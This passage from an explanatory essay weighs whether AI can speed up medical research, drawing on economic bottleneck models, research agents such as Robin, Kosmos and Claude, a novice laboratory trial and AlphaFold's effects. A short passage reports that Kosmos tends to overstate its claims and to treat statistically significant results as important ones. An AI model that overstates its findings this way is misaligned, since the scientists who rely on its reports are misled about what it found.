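If research runs ten times faster, reaching the lower end of Amodei's range, 50 years of progress in ten, requires the delay to fall to about five and a half years. Fitting 50 years into five requires no delay at all. The five-year forecast therefore works only if progress is measured by discoveries rather than treatments, or if research speeds up by much more than ten times.

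The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Years' worth of treatments delivered | *D* = 1 | *D* = 4 | *D* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery ten times as fast from year 0 | 91 | 64 | 28 |
| Discovery speeds up steadily, reaching ten times in year 5 | 69 | 42 | 14 |
| Half of discovery speeds up tenfold, half stays as it is | 51 | 37 | 19 |
| Trials can take only three times as many candidates | 28 | 22 | 14 |
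| Tenfold from year 0, counted over 20 years | 191 | 164 | 128 |

A slow start matters most when the delay is long, because when *D* is eight, only discoveries from the first two years have time to reach patients. A shortage of trial capacity matters most when the delay is short: if hospitals could test only three times as many drugs as now, even a one-year delay would give 28 years' worth of progress, the same as an eight-year delay with unlimited capacity.

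The 20-year row is more favorable to the optimists. Even with an eight-year delay, two decades would bring more than a century's worth of treatments. That matters much more to a child than to someone who already has cancer.

The formula also assumes that the delay was *D* years before AI arrived as well as after. If AI cut the delay from eight years to four, the drugs already in development would still arrive, and the decade would bring 68 years' worth instead of 64. The formula further assumes that discoveries don't depend on one another, that the usual share of them become treatments, and that a discovery in year six is as useful as one in year one. If ideas get harder to find, or a new drug is worth less once good ones exist, the later years would bring less than the table shows.

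### When the savings go to the slow steps

The formula that Hebenstreit and colleagues use gives each task a fixed amount of work, but a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, allows for this in a model that tries to answer Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence. In the model, progress per dollar depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

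How much the slowest tasks limit overall speed depends on which average is used to combine the speeds of all the tasks. The ordinary average of one and a million is about half a million. The harmonic average, which gives most weight to the smallest numbers, is about two. Computer scientists use the harmonic average to work out how fast a program runs when only part of it speeds up, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Adding up the time each task takes gives the same result. Jones uses the harmonic average for most of his examples.

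In the United States and other rich countries, salaries make up about two thirds of research spending, which leaves about a third for equipment, materials and buildings. Jones calculates that research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at everything covered by that third. The machines' tasks would no longer hold anything up, which would make research 1.5 times as fast, and the money spent on them would go to the people's tasks, which would speed it up by another factor of 1.5. If AI brought this improvement to only half of these tasks, because better software doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

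The results are very different when AI takes over work that people do now. An infinitely capable AI would make research four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, nine times as fast if it took over half, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90 percent. A tenfold speedup would require slightly more than half. With a milder bottleneck, halfway between the harmonic average and the average that doesn't cap the gain from a single huge improvement, Jones's equation gives a requirement of about 30 percent.

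So the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how intelligent it is. Jones concludes that millions of artificial geniuses wouldn't produce a tenfold speedup if people still had to do more than half of researchers' tasks. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. Amodei's virtual biologist could direct an experiment, but a technician or a robot would have to move the liquids, and in Jones's model the speedup depends heavily on which one does it.

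The model's accuracy depends on its estimate of the bottleneck. Jones bases that estimate on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that something close to the harmonic average fitted the typical field. However, that study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines. Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is persuasive about speeding up one task, but less so about an AI that improves many tasks at once, which is the case Amodei has in mind. Jones proposes measuring the bottleneck separately for each field by varying the effort on each task and seeing how the results change. He also calculates progress per dollar, so if AI attracted twice as much money into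 medical research, the pace would at first double again.

Health has further bottlenecks because people depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. Jones therefore expects that greatly longer lives would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia, diabetes and lung disease together. Ten times faster progress against only one of these diseases would improve life expectancy much less than outcomes for that disease.

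### Fewer wasted experiments

These calculations mostly leave out the chance that an experiment succeeds, which is the best reason to think they understate what AI could do. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) instead divide science into four stages (choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. Doubling the productivity of any one stage then doubles the total, even if the others don't improve.

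When drug trials are full, using AI to design candidates faster only adds to the queue, but designing better candidates yields more medicines from the same trials. Mahajan hopes for this gain in cancer. If one in ten candidates succeeds now, the gain can be at most tenfold.

Bad choices waste time in the laboratory as well. One of the eight researchers in the Vienna survey recalled spending 12 months on experiments to optimise the wrong thing. Better judgement at the start would have saved that year without any faster robots. The same researcher wasn't sure that an AI of human ability would have avoided the mistake, and pointed out that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

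Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI will struggle to match human judgement for roughly ten years, particularly where data are sparse. They think experiments and clinical trials may limit the overall gain for a long time. They would regard a rise in long-run economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year as transformational, though that is far less than a tenfold increase.

### Weak links in the whole economy

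The best-known version of the bottleneck argument comes from another economist named Jones, Charles Jones of Stanford, who applies it to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the slow steps "weak links". Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, he writes, but we aren't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only when machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

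Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy:

$$\text{gain in output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At zero it can't, and at one the gain from perfecting some of the tasks becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. They treat the cognitive work that AI might do as a third of the economy, and at 0.3 perfecting all of it would raise output by only 18 percent. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The argument therefore depends on σ, which economists find hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some work for decades, including health care tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused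 night.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Something similar may help to explain Eroom's law, since cheap DNA sequencing improved one step of drug development while the others still depended on people, animals and patients. The estimate is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement", and they mark the paper as preliminary.

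If AI continues the historical pattern, they project that growth will rise slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and that incomes in 2060 will be 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and become explosive around 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Charles Jones's work that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, even if AI itself keeps improving very quickly.

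Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.7 after changing some of his assumptions. We can infer little about medicine from Acemoglu's estimate, because he leaves out any effect of AI on the process of science, which he thinks is unlikely within ten years. A low growth forecast also doesn't refute Amodei, because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, by Benjamin Jones's figure, and medical research could speed up several times over while barely affecting national income for years.

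Most critics of the weak-link forecasts expect AI to improve faster than the forecasters do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious brake, while people who build AI expect large effects within decades or even years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after hearing Charles Jones speak, Bayesian Investor calls much of the talk sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects machines to take over the remaining tasks earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

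## Can AI do a biologist's work?

Benjamin Jones estimates that a tenfold speedup would require machines to take over slightly more than half of researchers' work. Amodei's virtual biologist would do all of it. Since 2025, several companies have released systems that attempt parts of this work. These systems are fast at reading, proposing ideas and analysing, but less reliable than their makers' headlines suggest. People still do nearly all of the laboratory work.

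### From the name of a disease to a drug

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and picks an action, such as searching for papers or running code. It then receives the result and picks the next action. Some agents can use many tools. According to Anthropic, Biomni, an agent from Stanford University, combines hundreds of databases, software packages and protocols in one system, so a researcher doesn't have to master each of them.

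Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, is the easiest to follow because its makers described every step. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease to start from: dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries.

1. **Reading.** Robin wrote general questions about the disease, and a search agent answered them from 151 papers. From the answers Robin listed ten processes that might cause the damage.
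2. **Choosing a test.** For each process, the search agent described a laboratory test that could imitate it. A language model compared the descriptions two at a time and ranked them. The winner was a test of how well certain cells at the back of the eye swallow debris, which they do poorly in patients.
3. **Proposing drugs.** After searching about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells. It wrote an assessment of each one and ranked them in the same way.
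4. **Experiment.** FutureHouse's scientists took the top five, treated cells with them and measured how many fluorescent beads the cells swallowed. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but beads were easier to get.
5. **Analysis.** The scientists uploaded the measurements with a short instruction. Several copies of an analysis agent can work on the same data, because one copy may reach a different answer from the next, and Robin then looks for the consensus.
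6. **Next round.** Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs.

Of the ten drugs the scientists tested in the second round, the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The analysis agent found that it increased phagocytosis (the process by which cells engulf material) 7.5-fold. When people analysed the same experiment, they found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses favour the drug, but they differ by a factor of about four, a large gap for a company deciding whether to pay for a trial.

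Ghareeb and colleagues call this the first time an AI system has autonomously discovered and validated a new drug candidate. By "validated" they mean that the drug worked on cells in a dish. The idea was also close to what was already known. Robin's search had turned up one paper in which a similar drug helped weak retinal cells swallow more, and other scientists had already suggested this class of drug for the wet form of the disease. In the first round the team tested only the five top-ranked drugs, so nobody can tell whether the ranking did better than picking five of the 30 at random.

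Connecting old findings can still save years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. Biologists understood how it acts on its target by 2010, but they discovered its effect on hearing about ten years later, by screening large numbers of compounds. Ghareeb and colleagues also list other drugs whose new uses came five to 22 years after the insight behind them. These examples support Amodei's claim about late discoveries better than his own CRISPR example does, because the missing step was mostly putting two facts together. But these are connections that worked. The literature also contains many plausible ones that don't, and someone has to test those too.

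### An answer that nobody had published

Google's Co-Scientist develops hypotheses and leaves the experiments to its users. After a scientist types in a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others stage debates between pairs of hypotheses and rework the winners. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) removed or altered these parts one at a time to see which mattered. For instance, giving the agent that criticises hypotheses access to web search stopped it from passing ideas that looked new but weren't plausible.

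The researchers scored Co-Scientist's hypotheses the way chess federations rate players, by who beats whom. Over 203 research goals, the scores kept rising as the system spent more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. The system judged these contests itself, so the rise shows only that it rated its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. In a smaller test, experts rated answers to 11 open biomedical problems without knowing which system had written each one, and they preferred Co-Scientist's to those of other AI systems.

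The laboratory checks are more informative. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of them killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses patients could plausibly receive. It also suggested new drug targets for liver scarring, and drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue.

In one test, biologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist about a puzzle they had solved but not yet published. Some pieces of DNA travel between bacteria inside the shells of viruses, and the biologists asked how the same pieces end up in many different species. Co-Scientist proposed that the pieces attach to the tails of different viruses, which would let them reach more species because a virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The biologists' own experiments had shown the same thing.

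The system couldn't have looked up that result, so this is good evidence that it can reason its way to a correct and non-obvious explanation. But it could use everything else in print, including any clues in earlier papers, and the biologists gave it a question they already knew was a good one. We also can't know from one success how often such a system would guess wrong on puzzles that nobody has solved.

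### Six months of research in half a day

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, which shares several researchers with FutureHouse, including Sam Rodriques. Given a data set and a broad objective, it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks to search the literature or analyse the data, then adds the results to a shared record and uses that record to plan the next cycle. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run, and that one 20-cycle run did the equivalent of six months of a scientist's work.

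The six-month figure comes from seven academic groups that collaborated on the project. They estimated how long they would have needed to reach the findings, and their answers averaged 6.1 months. Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate by allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to about 700 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work. More than half of that is reading, and no biologist would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If a biologist read only 150, the total would be about two months.

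Even so, 700 hours of work in 12 is a speedup of nearly 60-fold, not far from the factor of 100 that Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed for thinking tasks in the future. But a scientist then has to check the result. Experts tried to confirm 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them:

| Type of statement | Share that experts confirmed |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
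| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that joins the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that experts confirmed 11 of only 19 interpretive statements, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 40 and 75 percent. Interpretation is also where a biologist's judgement matters most. Mitchener and colleagues admit that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistically significant results with important ones.

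A typical report contains three or four stories with about 25 claims in each. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 20 of the report's claims would be wrong, but nothing marks them and there is no automatic way to find them. If checking took a scientist two full weeks, the speedup would fall from nearly 60-fold to about eightfold. That is still a large gain, but the scientist's time would then limit how fast the work goes.

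In one test, the AI system Kosmos analyzed unpublished measurements of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. The researchers had cooled mice by switching on certain brain cells, which protected the animals from brain injury. Kosmos reached the same conclusion as the researchers, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and nine of the 15 molecules it ranked as most important were also on their list. It then tried to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks instead, but couldn't do so reliably because the data showed how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

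Its most medically interesting result concerns ageing mice. In one of the first brain regions that Alzheimer's disease damages, older neurons made less of the enzymes that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell's membrane. When that fat is exposed on the outside, the brain's immune cells treat it as a sign that the cell should be removed, so Kosmos proposed that these neurons become targets. A second data set from another laboratory showed the same pattern more weakly, and the team saw a similar trend in brain cells from people with Alzheimer's. New ideas about the disease are badly needed, and this one came from existing data, but the evidence is a correlation. To find out whether restoring the enzymes protects neurons, researchers would have to restore them in animals and wait for the animals to age.

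People also did more of the work than "autonomous" suggests. Kosmos did best when people had already cleaned, labelled and normalised the data. In one project the team ran it for 35 cycles but found the story from cycle eight more coherent, and they rewrote the titles and summaries by hand before Kosmos produced the final report. In Hebenstreit's hypothetical three-year project, Kosmos would help with the 24 months of thinking but would not shorten the 12 months of laboratory work.

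### A new enzyme system, and a prior claim

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Claude agents had found an unfamiliar arrangement of genes in viruses that infect bacteria, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). The central gene encodes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes as tools, including in some gene-editing methods. The gene sits beside a second gene of unknown function and a long row of repeated DNA units, which resembles the repeats in CRISPR.

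Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of the enzymes in a huge DNA database, and narrowed them to 3,500 and then to 20. One agent noticed the repeats. It counted them, measured their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the literature for earlier descriptions of it, and filed a report for the scientists. Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for such an analysis. People did all the laboratory work that followed.

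Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in the company's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules during infection. This suggests that the enzyme may work with many different RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed.

A 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in one virus, along with the non-coding DNA next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system.

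Within days a second group claimed to have found the wider system as well. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched its own. He said he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, from the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports the same details, along with Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't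 see those conversations.

Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. He told CNN he thought it more plausible that people had a larger role in guiding the search than the announcement suggests (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Scripps News). Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

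If Mestre's account of his unpublished work is right, his group found the system first, but Claude could still have found it independently, as separate groups of people often do. Anthropic's best evidence that it did is in the agents' logs. Yoon and colleagues say that in these logs Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The model can therefore probably notice such a pattern without a hint, but this evidence doesn't show how much the biologists narrowed the search by choosing the enzyme, database and instructions. Outsiders could test this by rerunning the same instructions, or by giving the agents a different family of enzymes that nobody has been working on.

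Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be misleading, because the 21 hours cover only the search. Amodei wrote on X that the company suspects the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. The discovery is at the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s, when biologists had seen odd repeats in bacteria but didn't know what they were for. AI has made that kind of observation much easier. If Amodei is right about why CRISPR then took 25 years, agents should be able to work out what these repeats do far sooner, and the next few years will be a fair test of that.

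Scientists who weren't involved disagreed about how much the search itself achieved. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw it as a real change that an agent decides for itself what is interesting in the data, but he said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Finkelstein thinks these tools excel at finding rare things in large amounts of data, and can explore fields so tedious that students would give up.

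### Joining the agent to robots

In a self-driving laboratory, the agent also controls the experiment. It has to turn its plan into machine instructions specifying which liquid goes into which well of which plate, how much, at what temperature and for how long. Robots move the liquids, instruments measure the result, and software returns the readings to the agent, which chooses the next batch, so the work can continue while the staff sleep.

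Neither Robin nor Kosmos could close this loop by itself when its makers described it. Robin writes an outline of an experiment, and a person has to turn it into a precise protocol. Kosmos handles raw images and raw DNA-sequencing files poorly, though laboratory instruments produce many of both. Scripps News reports that Anthropic also relies on people for physical work for now, but is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely.

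The loop suits work in which each experiment is a small variation on the last one, as in protein engineering, where thousands of designs can go through the same test. Even there, success depends on the target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that when Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 different targets with little human help, the share of designs that worked ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Much of biology is less repetitive. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that a robot would have to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and that current robotics isn't close. The chemical leaching from a gasket in Rodriques's laboratory was that kind of problem.

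Small errors also add up over a long chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step project without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. Some of these errors are easy to fix. Luebbert and her colleagues asked several research agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database, and even the best weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable data set. When the team gave the agents conventional software that fetches the records in a fixed way, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Agents could therefore improve a good deal without smarter models, if people rebuild databases and instruments for them to use. Building robots that can handle a tissue sample as well as a technician is a much harder engineering problem.

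### 153 novices in a laboratory

Until robots improve, an AI biologist would have to rely on people to do its lab work. Trained technicians are scarce, so it matters whether AI can quickly make an untrained person useful for this work. One experiment has tested this directly, though its purpose was to find out whether AI might help someone make a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants received goals but no instructions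 for a series of standard tasks using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both groups overestimated how many novices would finish, and both expected AI to more than double the success rate.

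The participants with AI did better at some parts. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The staff tracked 22 steps across all the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining the data, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They ran this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

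AI was least useful where the answer had to be exactly right. People with AI ordered materials for the DNA assembly sooner, but they were no more likely to order the correct ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. By the end, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users did no better than light ones, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

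The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent technicians within eight weeks, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. So few participants finished the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have detected the effect only about a third of the time. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which can see, plan and check their work much better than those the participants mostly used. GPT-5, one of the strongest models available to them, arrived only in the seventh week. The trial provides almost no evidence about experts. A trained biologist can spot a wrong DNA sequence, knows what to ask next, and already has the manual skills the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a reason why AI has looked more useful in studies with experienced researchers. We would learn far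 more about the speed of medical research by repeating the trial with current models and a third group of working technicians than by running another written test of biological knowledge.

### What the drug companies report

Drug companies employ such experts, and they report larger gains. Novartis claims to have cut the path to a drug candidate from three years to between 18 months and two years, and Novo Nordisk claims to have cut its rounds of design and testing from 64 weeks to 12.

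The two claims are consistent. Novo Nordisk's loop saves one year, so a three-year project that used a similar loop, with nothing else changed, would take two years. Speeding up one step fivefold would therefore speed up the whole stage 1.5-fold, which is the low end of what Novartis reports. Saving 12 to 18 months would shorten the full 12-to-15-year path to a new drug by roughly a tenth.

No outsider has checked either company's figures. An average can also fall because a company takes on easier projects, such as drugs for well-understood targets, or because it declares a molecule ready earlier than it used to. Other claims are even harder to test. CNA reports that Bristol Myers Squibb told Reuters one of its candidates for sickle-cell disease wouldn't exist without its AI systems, and that Novartis said AI had helped it find five targets for kidney disease. AI that chose better targets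 would be more useful than AI that designed molecules faster, since a wrong target can waste all the work that follows. But it will take years of trials to find out whether these targets are good.

The companies also expect the gains to spread unevenly. Sanofi's head of computational research, Matt Truppo, said that without data to train a model on, "it breaks down very quickly", and that it may take some time for the company to extend its gains beyond the diseases it has the most data on. Neither Sanofi nor Novo Nordisk gives its data to the AI developers for training, so the general models learn mainly from public data, while the best records of which molecules failed, and why, stay inside the drug companies.

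Anthropic's own drug programmes are partly meant to give it experience of this kind. According to R&D World, it first planned to work on neglected diseases that ordinary drug companies wouldn't pursue, and its managers didn't say who would take a promising candidate into trials.

Sanofi has made one claim that goes beyond early discovery. It says an AI-based analysis of the underlying biology let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug, and saved at least a year. Novartis says it saves about as much time on the whole process of finding a drug candidate.

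## Can prediction replace laboratory experiments?

Sanofi says it saved a year by skipping a study. If computers could reliably predict experimental results, researchers could often do the same, avoiding much of the waiting for cells and animals that limits the speedup estimates. Predictions come closest to matching laboratory measurements for protein shapes. They are much less accurate for how a living cell reacts to a change, which is nearer to what drug researchers need to know.

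### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers usually measure the shape by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. Measuring one protein's shape can take months or years and cost around $100,000, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). A protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is much easier to find because biologists can read it from DNA. They know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have measured the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand.

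Trying every possible shape of a protein would take far too long. Even a chain of 100 amino acids has about $10^{47}$ possible shapes. Checking them all at ten trillion per second would take $10^{34}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

AlphaFold narrows the search with evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. By comparing related proteins from many species, AlphaFold can infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other. Cheap sequence data therefore contains much of the information about a protein's shape. AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough version from 2020, does nearly as well without a measured structure of a related protein to start from.

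DeepMind also had plenty of examples and a fair test. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that decades of laboratory work had produced about 170,000 public structures, which his team used for training. The test was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures have been measured in laboratories but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to the right place, and the judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winning team's average score rarely passed 40. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 two years later.

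AlphaFold 2 makes mistakes that matter to a drug designer. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 predicted structures with measured ones, in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that the program had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but proteins move, and a designer often needs the shape a protein takes when a drug or another protein is attached.

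### Structures, papers and drugs since 2021

DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* claims that these predictions have saved up to a billion years of research. Hassabis has called the work "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to the University of Cambridge. Measuring 200 million structures at five years each would take a billion years, but nobody was going to measure them all. A prediction saves research time only if somebody would otherwise have measured the structure or was stuck without it. Leaving out batches of near-duplicates, laboratories added about 8,500 protein structures a year to the public archive between 2017 and early 2024. At that pace, 200 million would take more than 23,000 years.

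Two studies have counted what researchers did. Hill and Stein used the public archive of structures and a database that links papers to the proteins they are about. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, used citations to identify papers and researchers that build on AlphaFold 2, then compared them with others in structural biology. Google DeepMind supported the second study, though Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods.

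| What the researchers counted | Change linked to AlphaFold 2 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| New measured structures, whole field | No clear change | Hill and Stein |
| Measured structures from researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 | 45 to 49% more | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Papers published by those researchers | 2.5% more | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Papers on proteins with no earlier measured structure, relative to proteins with one | 16 to 25% more | Hill and Stein |
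| Early drug tests on those proteins, by the same comparison | No clear change | Hill and Stein |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper building on AlphaFold 2 | About double | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Clinical citations of the researchers who build on it | No clear change | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |

The first two rows seem to conflict. If AlphaFold's users submit almost 50% more structures while the total stays level, either other laboratories are submitting fewer or the users would have submitted more even without AlphaFold. The second explanation is probably part of the answer, since Hill and Stein cite a study which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match users with similar researchers, but they say they can't establish cause and effect.

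Laboratories also kept running new experiments. Near the end of the period, more than 60 percent of new structures came from data collected after AlphaFold 2's release. Leading journals still publish the results as often as before, so the experiments probably aren't continuing only because some structural biologists prefer the work they trained for. Predictions have made the experiments easier. To turn X-ray data into a structure, researchers usually start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative, the share of X-ray projects that started from a similar shape rose by 21 percentage points from just under half, because a predicted shape can now serve as the starting point.

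The clearest gain is in basic research on neglected proteins. Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 important proteins. Roughly 8 percent already had a measured structure, so AlphaFold 2 added little new information about them. Papers on these proteins and on the rest had been growing at similar rates until the release, when papers on the rest pulled ahead, by 35 to 40 percent in 2024. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, likewise report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

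The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a little-known protein, led the team to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form the structure that Bouncer recognises. The team could test this idea without first working out Tmem81's shape, and further experiments supported it.

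Drug research hasn't followed so far. Hill and Stein counted experiments that test whether small molecules stick to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug, and found no shift towards the newly visible proteins by 2024. The count is noisy and misses much of what companies do in private. An American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 percent of these, so plenty of targets remain. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists must first learn what the unfamiliar proteins do and whether they matter in disease. If so, the extra basic research may lead to drugs later.

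When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the Innovation Growth Lab results, it highlighted the doubled chance of a clinical citation, but the researchers themselves gained no clear increase. Only 267 of the nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite AlphaFold 2's core papers are clinical publications. A small number is to be expected only a few years after the release, and clinical citations do not measure benefit to patients.

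### Designing proteins that stick to a target

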